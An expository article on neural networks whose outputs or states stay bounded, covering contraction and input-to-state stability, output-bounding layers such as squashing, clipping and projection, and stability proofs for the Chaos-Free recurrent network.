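# Stable neural networks with proven convergence: bounded-output architectures and what their guarantees cover

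## What bounded, stable and convergent mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants. It is built from layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of *weights*, adds further constants called *biases*, and applies a fixed function, the *activation*, to each result. In the simplest networks, the numbers pass through each layer once. Other networks feed their results back into themselves, so the numbers can grow without limit or keep changing without ever settling. Where that would cause harm, engineers build *bounded networks*, whose outputs or internal values provably stay within a fixed interval. These networks often come with a theorem that they are "stable" or that they "converge".

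"Stable" and "convergent" are used for several different properties: the network's values stay within bounds, its internal values settle, its training settles, or its answers are right. Proving one of these does not prove the next, as we can see even in a network with a single adjustable number.

### A network as a repeated update

A recurrent network reads a sequence of inputs, one per time step, and carries a list of internal values from each step to the next. That list is its *state*. With x(k) for the state at step k and u(k) for the input, one step of the network is

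x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)),

where the function F contains the weights. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, work with the common form x(k+1) = f(Ax(k) + Bu(k)), in which A and B are weight matrices and f applies an activation to each entry. An iterated network obeys the same equation with an input that never changes: it runs one layer over and over and delivers a result once the state has stopped moving. In both cases the sequence x(0), x(1), x(2), … is an *orbit* or *trajectory*.

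A popular activation is tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens towards −1 on the left and 1 on the right. (Curves that flatten like this are *saturating* activations.) One tanh unit with one weight w and no input makes the smallest recurrent network there is:

x(k+1) = tanh(w x(k)).

Since tanh always lies strictly between −1 and 1, so does every orbit from the first step on, for any w. Here are the first six steps from x(0) = 0.1 for three weights.

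| w | x(0) | x(1) | x(2) | x(3) | x(4) | x(5) | x(6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.197 | 0.375 | 0.636 | 0.854 | 0.936 | 0.954 |
| −2 | 0.100 | −0.197 | 0.375 | −0.636 | 0.854 | −0.936 | 0.954 |

A *fixed point* is a state x* that the update leaves unchanged for a given constant input, so x* = F(x*). With w = 0.5 the only fixed point is 0, and all orbits converge to it. With w = 2 there are three fixed points. Zero is unstable, because a small deviation from it roughly doubles at each step. The other two, near 0.957 and −0.957, are stable, because a small deviation from either shrinks about sixfold per step. Orbits that start positive converge to the positive one, and orbits that start negative converge to the negative one. With w = −2, zero is the only fixed point and is unstable, so every orbit that starts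 elsewhere ends up alternating between values near 0.957 and −0.957. Solving x* = F(x*) therefore doesn't show whether orbits that start elsewhere converge to x*.

The property that all three weights share is a *forward invariant set*: a region X such that

F(x, u) ∈ X for every x in X and every admissible input u.

Once a state is inside X, it never leaves, but this doesn't determine what it does there. As shown above, even a single tanh unit, which is a simple case, can have one rest state, two rest states or a permanent oscillation within the same interval (−1, 1). Standard gated networks, which use gates to control how much of the old state survives each step, can behave chaotically without diverging. In *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in their search for better-behaved designs.

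### Lipschitz constants and contraction

To get from "stays inside" to "settles", one needs some control over how the update treats distances. The *Lipschitz constant* of F is the largest factor by which F can stretch the distance between two points. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, write it as

Lip(F) = the smallest ℓ with ‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ ℓ ‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

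which for a smooth F equals the largest norm of its derivative. The derivative of tanh(wx) is steepest at 0, where it equals w, so the Lipschitz constant of the example is |w|. It is a worst case over the whole space, and a value above 1 does not show that anything diverges. At w = 2 the constant is 2 and every orbit still comes to rest.

An update is a *contraction* if its Lipschitz constant in x is some ρ below 1, whatever the input. Two trajectories x and y that receive the same inputs then approach each other at least geometrically:

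‖x(k) − y(k)‖ ≤ ρᵏ ‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

For a constant input much more follows, by a theorem that goes back to Stefan Banach in 1922.

**Contraction mapping theorem.** Let F map a non-empty closed set X into itself, with Lipschitz constant ρ < 1 on X. Then F has exactly one fixed point x* in X, and every orbit starting in X converges to x*, with ‖x(k) − x*‖ ≤ ρᵏ ‖x(0) − x*‖.

*Proof sketch.* Each step of an orbit is at most ρ times as long as the previous one, so the step lengths have a finite sum and the orbit converges to a limit. This limit is a fixed point because F is continuous. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, then d ≤ ρd, so d = 0.

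For w = 0.5, ten steps therefore bring any starting state at least 1,024 times closer to 0. In the borderline case w = 1, all orbits still converge to 0, but the distance shrinks only like √(3/(2k)), so the state is still about 0.012 away after 10,000 steps. This convergence is not a contraction, because no single factor below 1 covers every step.

Whether an update counts as a contraction depends on how one measures distance. Take the linear map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂). If the size of a vector is its largest entry, this map can stretch distances by 2.5. Give the second coordinate ten times the weight, so that the size is the larger of |x₁| and 10|x₂|, and the Lipschitz constant drops to 0.7. Both figures are correct, and only the second one proves convergence. So a claim of contraction has to name its norm, and a failure in the ordinary Euclidean norm is no refutation.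 Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, proved that for differentiable updates contraction, in a suitable and possibly state-dependent measure of distance, is equivalent to a bound of the form

‖x(k) − y(k)‖ ≤ κ ρᵏ ‖x(0) − y(0)‖, with κ ≥ 1 and ρ < 1.

The factor κ comes from converting back to the ordinary norm, in which two trajectories may move apart for a while before they move closer together.

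Contraction does not determine where trajectories go, and it does not even keep them bounded if the input is unbounded. In x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + k, the distance between any two trajectories halves at every step while both grow without bound. Tran and colleagues' comparison of convergence notions depends on the same distinction between contraction and boundedness, since solutions that approach each other may all be unbounded. A designer who wants both properties therefore has to ensure each separately.

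### When inputs keep arriving

A network that receives a new input at every step usually has no fixed point to converge to, so control engineers use two other properties. Both are defined using two types of function. The first, β(s, k), grows with s and decays to zero as k increases. The second, γ(s), is zero at s = 0 and grows with s.

*Input-to-state stability* (ISS) bounds the size of the state by a fading term from the start plus terms set by the inputs and biases. In the version of De Carli and colleagues,

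‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γᵤ(largest input so far) + γ_b(‖b‖),

where b is the bias vector. Take the tanh unit with an input added, x(k+1) = tanh(0.5x(k) + u(k)). Since |tanh(s)| ≤ |s|, each step gives |x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + |u(k)|, and summing the geometric series gives |x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x(0)| + 2 max|u|. Inputs no larger than 0.1 eventually hold the state within 0.2 of zero. The plain tanh bound gives only 1.

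ISS requires more than boundedness. With no input and no bias, the right-hand side of the ISS bound goes to zero, so the state must too. At w = 2 the state goes to ±0.957 instead, so the unit is bounded but not ISS. An ISS bound can also be true but useless. With w = 0.5 and a constant bias of 1, the same calculation shows only that the state is eventually within 2 of zero, and tanh already keeps it within 1.

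A unit can be ISS even if its starting state has a lasting effect. In the unit x(k+1) = tanh(2u(k)x(k)), the input instead multiplies the state, as it does in a gate. While |u| stays at or below 0.5, the state fades to zero at least as fast as in the w = 1 case. Larger inputs can prevent it from fading, but its magnitude never exceeds 1, which is less than 2 max|u|. The unit is therefore ISS, with γᵤ(s) = 2s. If the input is held at 1, the unit becomes the w = 2 example, and two copies that start at 0.1 and −0.1 end up about 1.9 apart despite receiving identical inputs.

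*Incremental ISS* rules this out. For two trajectories x and y with inputs u and v it requires

‖x(k) − y(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, k) + γ(largest ‖u(j) − v(j)‖ so far).

If the inputs agree, the second term vanishes and the trajectories merge. As D'Amico and colleagues put it, the inputs alone determine the state in the long run. A contraction whose update is also Lipschitz in the input, with constant ℓ, always has this property, because the geometric series yields β = ρᵏ‖x(0) − y(0)‖ and a γ of ℓ/(1 − ρ) times the input difference. Davydov and Bullo give the continuous-time counterpart. The definition does not set how fast the trajectories merge, because β may fade as slowly as in the w = 1 case. It also does not make the state settle when the input keeps changing, so under a periodic input the state keeps moving as long as the input does.

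### Stable by design, and stable under a condition

D'Amico and colleagues prove incremental ISS under a condition that reduces to |w| < 1 for the tanh unit with an added input. The theorem covers only weights that satisfy the condition, so someone has to check that the trained weights do. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. At w = 1 it fails, although two trajectories under equal inputs still converge to each other, so failing the condition means only that the proof does not apply.

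A network is *stable by design* if the theorem holds for every value of the weights. For the tanh unit, we can ensure this by setting w = tanh(v) and training v, which can be any real number. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues describe direct parameterisations that do the same for networks of realistic size, so unconstrained training cannot leave the stable region.

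A property guaranteed "by design" holds for any weights, but not necessarily under all other conditions. The guarantee doesn't ensure a useful speed of convergence. At v = 4 the weight is 0.9993, and a state near zero takes about a thousand steps to halve. The guarantee may also depend on an assumption about the inputs, which must lie between −1 and 1 in De Carli and colleagues' theorems. Guaranteeing one property also doesn't necessarily guarantee another. Their paper covers a design that is ISS for all weights but provably incrementally ISS only for some, and a simplified variant that is incrementally ISS for all weights.

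### Training is a second process

Everything so far took the weights as given. Training changes them, and with them F. In its plainest form, gradient descent, it collects the weights in a vector θ, measures the network's error on data by a loss J(θ), and repeats

θ(j+1) = θ(j) − η ∇J(θ(j)),

with a small step size η. This too is an iterated update, with the weights in the role of the state. The same vocabulary applies to it, and Davydov and Bullo list gradient descent on a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl) among their examples of contractions. The loss of a neural network is seldom of that shape.

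*State convergence* means that x(k) settles while the weights stay fixed. *Training convergence* means that the weights, the loss or the gradient settle as j grows. Neither implies the other. For example, training can converge to a network whose state keeps oscillating. Suppose the only observation is that the state 0.5 moves to −0.762 in one step, which the weight w = −2 fits. Gradient descent from w = 0 with a small step size moves steadily towards −2, and the loss falls smoothly to zero. Until w passes −1, every orbit of the network converges to 0. After that, nearly every orbit oscillates forever, but the loss curve doesn't show the change.

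The reverse can happen just as easily. With w = tanh(v) and too large a step size, training can oscillate forever, even though the state converges to 0 for each weight that training produces. Both processes can also converge to a wrong answer. If the real system settles at 0.3, a tanh unit with |w| < 1 and no bias will still settle at 0, no matter how long it is trained.

Published guarantees tend to cover only one process. De Carli and colleagues trained their networks for 2,000 passes through the data with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and kept the weights with the lowest error on held-out sequences. Their theorems all concern the network's state, and none gives a reason to expect Adam to converge.

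### Where such networks are used

The networks in this literature are most often used to model industrial plants, learning from recorded inputs and outputs how a plant responds. De Carli and colleagues model the acidity in a neutralisation reactor and the water level in a system of four connected tanks. If the effect of the starting state fades in the model but not in the plant, the model will misrepresent the plant, so a stability guarantee for the model assumes that the plant is stable in the same sense. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini tested this assumption for the four tanks in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020). They simulated the tanks from 2,000 random starting conditions and input sequences, found that the incremental ISS bounds held, and then trained a model with the same property. The simulations are good numerical evidence that the tanks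 have this property, but not a proof.

*Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems* (2021) applies such a network to internal model control, in which the controller runs a model of the plant alongside the plant itself. The network's correct starting state is unknown, but with incremental ISS the effect of a wrong guess fades over time. The same property provides a simple *observer*, which estimates a state that no sensor measures. The observer is a copy of the model, run on the same inputs from any starting state until the effect of that starting state fades. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, prove that under mild matching conditions a contracting observer works together with a controller that makes the plant contracting, even if the combined system is not itself a contraction.

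*Equilibrium networks* replace a stack of layers with one layer that is applied repeatedly until its state settles at a fixed point, which determines the output. The iteration does not represent a plant or the passage of time. Contraction guarantees that a single fixed point exists and that the iteration converges to it from any starting state. Without that guarantee, a layer that behaves like the unit at w = 2 would return different outputs for the same input depending on the starting state, and a layer that behaves like the unit at w = −2 would almost never settle and produce an output.

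## Choosing how to keep the values inside an interval

A designer can bound a network's output, its state, or both. The methods below do this by changing the network's computation. Adding a penalty to the loss whenever an output leaves its allowed range discourages violations at the training points but guarantees nothing elsewhere. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, compared such a penalty with limits built into the last layer. They trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. Averaged over five runs, the largest violation was 3.16 for the plain network, 3.70 for the penalised one, and zero for the one with built-in limits. When the training points covered the whole test range, the penalised network still exceeded its limits by up to 0.69.

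### Squashing the output

The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps every real number to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Apply it to the raw result z of the last layer (the *pre-activation*) and rescale:

y = a + (b − a) σ(z).

Since 0 < σ(z) < 1, y lies strictly between a and b for all inputs and weights. Rescaling tanh gives the same family of outputs, because tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1.

On a computer, rounding can put the output exactly on an endpoint of the interval or slightly past it. In single precision, σ(z) becomes exactly 1 from about z = 17. The rescaling can also overshoot. With a = −0.1 and b = 0.3, double precision gives a + (b − a) = 0.30000000000000004. If the output must never exceed the limit, it's worth clipping the result as well.

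The price of squashing is *saturation*. The slope of the logistic function is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which shrinks quickly towards either end.

| Output σ(z) | Pre-activation z | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.0010 |

Training multiplies the error signal by this slope. Suppose the output is 0.99 and the target is 0. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient at the pre-activation is 0.99 × 0.0099, or about 0.0098, so a badly wrong output gets almost no correction. With the log loss, −t ln y − (1 − t) ln(1 − y) for a target t, the slope cancels and the gradient is y − t = 0.99, about a hundred times larger. Ye (2026) derives this for yes-or-no labels in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, and the same algebra works for any target between 0 and 1. The log loss removes the slope only at the last layer, so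 saturated units deeper in the network still pass on very little gradient.

Saturation is common in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which actions to take. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined one policy trained with soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm that draws random actions and squashes them with tanh. In that policy, 46.4% of the samples fell beyond about ±2.18, where the slope of tanh is below 0.05. Saturation also weakens the effect of the random noise that such algorithms add to try out new actions, as *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) describes. At z = 4, noise of ±1 moves the output only between 0.995 and 0.9999.

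*Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) clips z before applying tanh and reports slightly better behaviour than with clipping alone, but gives no figures. This narrows the output range, since clipping z at ±2 limits the output to ±0.964. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) scales the gradient instead of using tanh. It multiplies a gradient that would raise an output p by (p_max − p)/(p_max − p_min), and one that would lower it by (p − p_min)/(p_max − p_min). If p passes a limit, the corresponding factor becomes negative and pushes p back. This rule acts only during training, so a new input can still produce a value outside the range, and the network is therefore not bounded by the definition used here.

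### Clipping and projection

Clipping replaces z by the nearest point of the interval:

y = min(max(z, a), b).

Clipping the raw output to [a, b] guarantees the bound and lets y reach a and b exactly, which a squashed output cannot do. The slope of the clipping function is 1 inside the interval and 0 outside. If the interval is [0, 1], the raw output is 1.3 and the target is 0.7, the loss is positive but its gradient with respect to the raw output is zero. With the same target, a logistic output of 0.99 would still get a small correction.

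In practice, training on other examples often frees a stuck one, because it changes the weights they all share. Min and Azizan showed this with a tiny network that had two outputs, one of them limited to 0.9. Trained on a single example with a small step size, the network stopped at a point with zero gradient. Training resumed when they added a second example or made the step size ten times larger. They also suggest a warm start, in which the network trains for a few passes without the limit before it is added.

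Their layer extends clipping to combinations of outputs, such as a total. Let f be the vector of raw outputs, and require l ≤ Af ≤ u, where each row of the matrix A describes one combination. The layer returns

P(f) = f + A⁺[max(0, l − Af) − max(0, Af − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

*Proof of the bound.* Multiply by A. Since AA⁺ is the identity, A P(f) equals Af with each entry clipped to its own interval.

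The inverse exists only if the rows of A are linearly independent, so there can't be more combinations than outputs. For example, limiting each of five outputs and their sum gives six combinations, which is too many. The gradient vanishes whenever the loss gradient lies in the span of the rows whose limits are violated.

For other convex sets, a layer can return the point of the set closest to its input, called the *orthogonal projection*. *Pinet* (2025) does this by splitting the set into two parts that are each easy to project onto. *HardNet++* (2026) handles nonlinear constraints by correcting the output repeatedly, and proves that the output reaches the allowed set in the limit. This guarantee is weaker than the others in this section because the output may still violate a constraint after any finite number of corrections.

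Clipping also works on a state. It never increases the distance between two states in the Euclidean or largest-entry norm, so an update that contracts in one of these norms still contracts in that norm when clipped. But clipping alone does not make an update contract. For example, the update x(k+1) = −2x(k), clipped to [−1, 1], ends up alternating between −1 and 1 from any start except 0.

*A Discontinuous Neural Network for Non-Negative Sparse Approximation* (Arts, Cordts and colleagues, 2016) proves convergence for a clipped state in continuous time. The state follows dx/dt = Aᵀu − AᵀAx, except that an entry stops at zero instead of going negative. It converges to the non-negative x for which Ax is closest to the input u, provided that no column of A is a linear combination of the others. The paper also extends the argument to upper and lower limits on each entry. The convergence comes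 from the term −AᵀAx, which under that condition pulls the state back in every direction, while the clipping only keeps the entries within their limits.

### Gates and leaks

A gated network can keep its state in bounds by averaging. Let c(k) be a candidate state with entries between −1 and 1, for instance the output of a tanh, and let z(k) be a gate with entries between 0 and 1. The update, applied entry by entry, is

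h(k+1) = z(k) h(k) + (1 − z(k)) c(k).

*Proof of invariance.* If |h(k)| ≤ 1, then |h(k+1)| ≤ z(k) + (1 − z(k)) = 1.

Gated recurrent units, which Bonassi and colleagues used to model the four tanks, update their state this way. If the state starts inside [−1, 1], it stays there for all weights. If it starts outside, it may take a long time to enter. With the gate held at 0.999, its excess over 1 can take about 700 steps to halve.

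Averaging keeps the state inside the interval only if the two factors sum to at most 1. Many networks instead use separate gates for the old state and the candidate, h(k+1) = f h(k) + i c(k). With both gates at 0.99 and a candidate of 1, the state climbs toward 99, and trained gates can be even closer to 1. Passing the old state through tanh first keeps each term below 1 in size, so the state stays within [−2, 2]. A gated network in the next section has the same bound. Averaging doesn't make the state settle either. With z = 0 and c = tanh(−2h), the update is the oscillating unit from the previous section.

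A *leak* removes a fixed fraction λ of the state at every step, with λ between 0 and 1. If the new contribution g(k) is at most κ in size, the update is

h(k+1) = (1 − λ) h(k) + g(k), with |g(k)| ≤ κ.

*Proof of the bound.* Applying the triangle inequality at each step and summing the geometric series gives

|h(k)| ≤ (1 − λ)ᵏ |h(0)| + (κ/λ)(1 − (1 − λ)ᵏ).

The first term decays to zero and the second never exceeds κ/λ. So the interval [−κ/λ, κ/λ] is forward invariant, and states that start outside it approach it geometrically.

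With λ = 0.1 and κ = 1, the limit is 10. A state that starts at 100 is within 10.5 after 50 steps, whatever the contributions are. Without the leak, the update is h(k+1) = h(k) + g(k), and capping g limits only the size of each step. A thousand steps of size 1 in the same direction move the state by 1,000. Keeping the state bounded therefore requires something besides capped updates, such as a leak or a clip on the state itself.

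If λ is trainable, the bound κ/λ changes during training, and it grows without limit if training pushes λ towards zero, which may happen. Scaling the contribution by λ as well prevents this growth. The update h(k+1) = (1 − λ)h(k) + λg(k) is again an average, so it keeps the state within κ for every λ. A small λ preserves old information for longer, and a later section covers how stronger guarantees affect long memory.

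The leak bounds the state but does not determine how it behaves within those bounds when g depends on h. With λ = 0.1 and g = tanh(2h), the state has two stable fixed points, near 10 and −10. With g = −tanh(2h), the state ends up alternating between about 0.2 and −0.2, unless it lands exactly on 0.

### Normalising to a sphere or a simplex

Dividing a vector v by its length puts it on a sphere:

h = r v/‖v‖.

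Normalisation sets h = rv/‖v‖, which has length r, so every entry of h lies in [−r, r]. Rescaling v has no effect on h, so the gradient along v is zero. The formula fails at v = 0, and near 0 a tiny change in v can move h to the opposite side of the sphere. Adding a small constant to the denominator fixes this, and h then lies inside the sphere. Many normalisation layers multiply the result by a trainable factor, and the bound then depends on how training changes that factor.

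A *simplex* is the set of vectors with non-negative entries that sum to 1, such as probabilities. The usual way to produce one is the softmax,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The softmax outputs p₁, …, pₙ are all positive, and they sum to 1 because the denominator is the sum of the numerators. Softmax can also keep a single number in [a, b] if the network outputs Σ pᵢvᵢ, a weighted average of fixed values v₁, …, vₙ in [a, b]. The derivative of pᵢ with respect to its own pre-activation is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so softmax saturates as the logistic function does.

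It is harder for a network to learn from data to make its outputs sum to exactly 1 than to keep them inside an interval. If the outputs stay inside the interval with some margin on a closed and bounded set of inputs, small enough changes to the weights won't push them out, but almost any small change breaks an equality. *Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, proves a related result for networks with smooth activations such as tanh and more weights than they need to fit the data. Among the weights that fit the data perfectly, those that also satisfy the equality at every input form a set of measure zero, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely misses them. The proof assumes that the perfectly fitting weights form one connected set, which isn't always true. It also leaves open whether training can satisfy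 the equality approximately, which is enough for many applications.

### Output layers for a general convex set

Suppose two outputs must be non-negative and sum to at most 1. Their allowed region is a triangle, and squashing each output separately won't keep them inside it. Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, use rays instead. Fix a point p in the interior of a convex set C, and let the network produce a direction r and a number s. The layer finds how far the ray from p can go before it leaves C,

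ᾱ = max{α ≥ 0 : p + αr ∈ C},

and returns

y = p + σ(s) ᾱ r.

*Proof of the bound.* Both p and p + ᾱr belong to C. Since C is convex, it also contains the segment between them, and y lies on that segment.

For linear limits aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ, the distance ᾱ is the smallest of the ratios (bᵢ − aᵢᵀp)/(aᵢᵀr) over the limits with aᵢᵀr > 0. In the triangle, with p = (0.25, 0.25) and r = (1, 0), the ray meets only the limit on the sum, at ᾱ = (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5, so y = (0.25 + 0.5σ(s), 0.25). The method doesn't need to solve an optimisation problem. With n outputs and m limits, the work grows like nm if the limits are linear and n²m if they are quadratic. *RAYEN* (2023) also covers second-order cones and linear matrix inequalities. A linear matrix inequality requires a matrix that depends linearly on the outputs to be positive semidefinite.

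The method has a few weak points. Doubling r halves ᾱ and leaves y unchanged, so the length of r gets no gradient. At r = 0 the direction is undefined, and two tiny vectors r that point opposite ways give outputs on opposite sides of p. The set must also be bounded along the ray, or ᾱ is infinite. The factor σ(s) saturates as before. When Konstantinov and Utkin trained classifiers on 400 photographs of 40 faces, their layer converged more slowly than softmax under the log loss.

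A variant lets the network produce an ordinary vector u. If u lies in C the layer returns it unchanged, and otherwise it returns the point q(u) where the ray from p to u leaves C. All points further out on the same ray then give the same output, so the gradient along the ray is zero, as with clipping. Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, replace this with

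y = p + m(‖u − p‖²)(q(u) − p),

where q(u) = u inside C and m rises smoothly from a positive value towards 1. Different vectors u now always give different outputs, and wherever the layer is differentiable, its derivative is an invertible matrix. It still saturates, because the slope along the ray tends to zero far outside C. It also never reaches the boundary. If u stays within distance M of p, the output falls short of a boundary point at distance t (with t ≤ M) by at least (1 − m(M²))t.

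Schneider and Kuhn compared these layers on two tasks, with five random seeds each. The first was to divide a portfolio among 11 assets, with at most 25% in any one, and was scored by the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation). Their soft layer reached 0.70, RAYEN 0.60 and orthogonal projection 0.44. The second was to send ride-sharing cars to city zones. The soft layer and RAYEN both served 84% of demand, and orthogonal projection served 72%. Orthogonal projection did worst on both tasks, which fits the explanation that it loses gradients. The soft layer did better than RAYEN only on the portfolio task.

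### A bounded state with a free readout

Recurrent networks often compute their output from the state with a linear layer, y = Wh + b. If every entry of h is at most H in size, then

|yᵢ| ≤ H Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| + |bᵢ|.

The bound on the output y is finite for any given network, but it depends on the trained weights W and bias b. With 64 state entries in (−1, 1) and weights of size 0.5, the output can be anywhere within 32 of its bias, and further training can raise that figure. A bounded state therefore isn't enough to determine an output bound before training. To get one, a designer can squash or clip y, or limit the row sums of |W| and the size of b. Otherwise, the designer has to compute the bound from the finished weights.

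### What bounding the output costs

In principle, bounding only the output barely limits which functions a network can approximate. By the universal approximation theorem, sufficiently large ordinary networks can approximate any continuous function on a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs as closely as we like. Networks with squashed outputs can do the same for continuous functions whose values stay inside the interval.

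Let t be a continuous target on a compact set K, with values strictly between a and b. For every ε > 0, some network with the squashed output a + (b − a)σ(z) stays within ε of t on all of K.

*Proof.* Because K is compact, t attains its minimum and maximum there, so it stays a positive distance from a and b. The pre-activation that reproduces t exactly, z*(x) = ln[(t(x) − a)/(b − t(x))], is therefore continuous and bounded on K. Some ordinary network z is within 4ε/(b − a) of z* on K. The slope of the squashed output with respect to z is at most (b − a)/4, so the output is within ε of t.

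A network can still approximate a target that touches a or b, because we can first shrink the target slightly towards the middle of the interval. Schneider and Kuhn prove the general version for convex sets this way. But the pre-activations must grow as the output approaches either end. To come within 0.001 of the upper end of [0, 1], z must be about 6.9. When the real limits are wider than the range of the data, leaving a margin helps. If targets run from 0 to 1 and the output range is [−0.05, 1.05], a target of 1 needs a z of only about 3.0, where the logistic slope is 0.043.

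If the target lies in [a, b], clipping an output to that interval never moves it further from the target, so a clipped network is at least as accurate as the same network without clipping. Min and Azizan prove a similar result for limits on combinations of outputs, with a constant factor that depends on the coefficient matrix A.

Where the target lies a distance d outside the interval, the error is at least d, whichever method is used and however large the network is. The theorems also establish only that suitable weights exist, not how large the network must be or whether training will find them.

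### The methods compared

| Method | Bound | Gradient behaviour | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or tanh output | Strictly inside (a, b), for all weights | Shrinks towards the ends; 0.0099 at a logistic output of 0.99 | Correct answers; that training escapes saturation |
| Clipping or projection | The closed interval or set | Zero outside the interval; for a set, zero in the blocked directions | Settling of a clipped state; training from a stuck start |
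| Gate that averages | [−1, 1], if the state starts there | Small where the gate or candidate saturates | Settling; forgetting the starting state |
| Leak λ with contributions up to κ | κ/λ, approached from any start | Old states fade by 1 − λ per step, apart from feedback through g | Settling, when g depends on the state |
| Division by the length | Sphere of radius r | Zero along the vector; very large near 0 | Settling; any bound after a trainable rescaling |
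| Softmax | Non-negative entries that sum to 1 | Shrinks as one entry nears 1 | That the entries are accurate probabilities |
| Ray into a convex set | The set C, if it is bounded along each ray | Zero for the length of r; shrinks as σ(s) saturates | Behaviour at r = 0; speed of training |
| Bounded state, linear readout | Depends on the trained W and b | The readout itself does not saturate | Any output bound fixed before training |

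## Making a recurrent network forget its starting state

A bounded state can depend on its starting value forever, as it does in the tanh unit with w = 2. Incremental ISS rules this out. Some networks have this property by design, while others have it only if their weights meet a condition. De Carli and colleagues prove results of both kinds for two closely related networks.

### The Chaos-Free Network

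Laurent and von Brecht proposed the *Chaos-Free Network* (CFN) in 2017 for language modelling. Each layer carries a state h and updates it by

h(k+1) = f(k) tanh(h(k)) + i(k) c(k), with

f(k) = σ(W_f u(k) + R_f h(k) + b_f),

i(k) = σ(W_i u(k) + R_i h(k) + b_i),

c(k) = tanh(W_h u(k) + b_h).

The update multiplies vectors entry by entry. The *forget gate* f controls how much of the old state remains in the new state, and the *input gate* i controls how much of the candidate c is added. The W matrices multiply the layer's input, and the R matrices multiply its state. In a stack of layers, each layer takes the new state of the layer below as its input.

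As the previous section showed, passing the old state through tanh keeps every entry of the new state within [−2, 2], since |h(k+1)| ≤ |tanh(h(k))| + |c(k)| ≤ 2.

This holds for all weights and inputs, and a state that starts outside the interval enters it after one step. To prove ISS, one also needs a limit on the forget gate that is strictly below 1. De Carli and colleagues assume that the network's inputs lie between −1 and 1. Every layer's inputs then lie between −2 and 2, because the deeper layers receive states. Write ‖M‖ for the largest row sum of absolute values in a matrix M, and [M, N] for two matrices side by side. The forget gate never exceeds

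f_max = σ(‖[2W_f, 2R_f, b_f]‖) < 1.

*Proof of ISS.* Since |tanh(s)| ≤ |s| and i < 1, each step gives

‖h(k+1)‖ ≤ f_max ‖h(k)‖ + ‖W_h‖ ‖u(k)‖ + ‖b_h‖,

and summing the geometric series gives

‖h(k)‖ ≤ f_maxᵏ ‖h(0)‖ + (‖W_h‖ max‖u‖ + ‖b_h‖)/(1 − f_max).

f_max is less than 1 for any finite weights, so a CFN layer is ISS by design, and so is a stack of CFN layers. The proof works because the candidate c doesn't depend on the state. Most gated networks add a term R_h h inside the candidate, which would change the factor multiplying ‖h(k)‖ to f_max + ‖R_h‖, and this can exceed 1.

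The name "Chaos-Free" refers to the network without input. If u and b_h are zero, the candidate is zero and the state decays to zero. Under a constant input, the state of a CFN can still depend on its starting value or keep oscillating. For example, a single unit with W_f = R_f = 0, W_h = 3, no biases and a constant input of 1 has f = 0.5 and c ≈ 0.995. With W_i = −10 and R_i = 20, the input gate is nearly shut for small h and nearly open for large h. A state that starts at 0 then settles near 0.0001, and one that starts at 1 settles near 1.44. With the signs of W_i and R_i reversed, a state that starts at 0 eventually alternates between about 0.40 and 1.07. Both units satisfy the ISS bound and stay in [−2, 2], but the first is not incrementally ISS because its final state depends on where it starts.

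### When two copies must merge

To find out which CFNs forget their starting state, compare two copies of a layer with the same weights. One has state h and input u, and the other has state h′ and input u′. Adding and subtracting f tanh(h′) and i c′ splits the difference between their next states into four parts:

f (tanh h − tanh h′) + (f − f′) tanh h′ + i (c − c′) + (i − i′) c′.

The slope of tanh is at most 1 and the slope of σ is at most ¼. The candidate's size never exceeds c_max = tanh(‖[2W_h, b_h]‖). With d = ‖h − h′‖ and e = ‖u − u′‖, the parts have these bounds:

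| Part | Where the difference comes from | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| f (tanh h − tanh h′) | What survives of the old states | f_max d |
| (f − f′) tanh h′ | Forget gates that open by different amounts | ¼‖R_f‖ d + ¼‖W_f‖ e |
| i (c − c′) | Different candidates | ‖W_h‖ e |
| (i − i′) c′ | Input gates that open by different amounts | c_max (¼‖R_i‖ d + ¼‖W_i‖ e) |

Collecting the factors of d gives

ρ = f_max + ¼‖R_f‖ + ¼‖R_i‖ c_max.

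If ρ < 1, each step multiplies the distance between the copies by at most ρ, apart from what the input difference adds, so the layer is incrementally ISS. A stack is incrementally ISS if every layer has ρ < 1.

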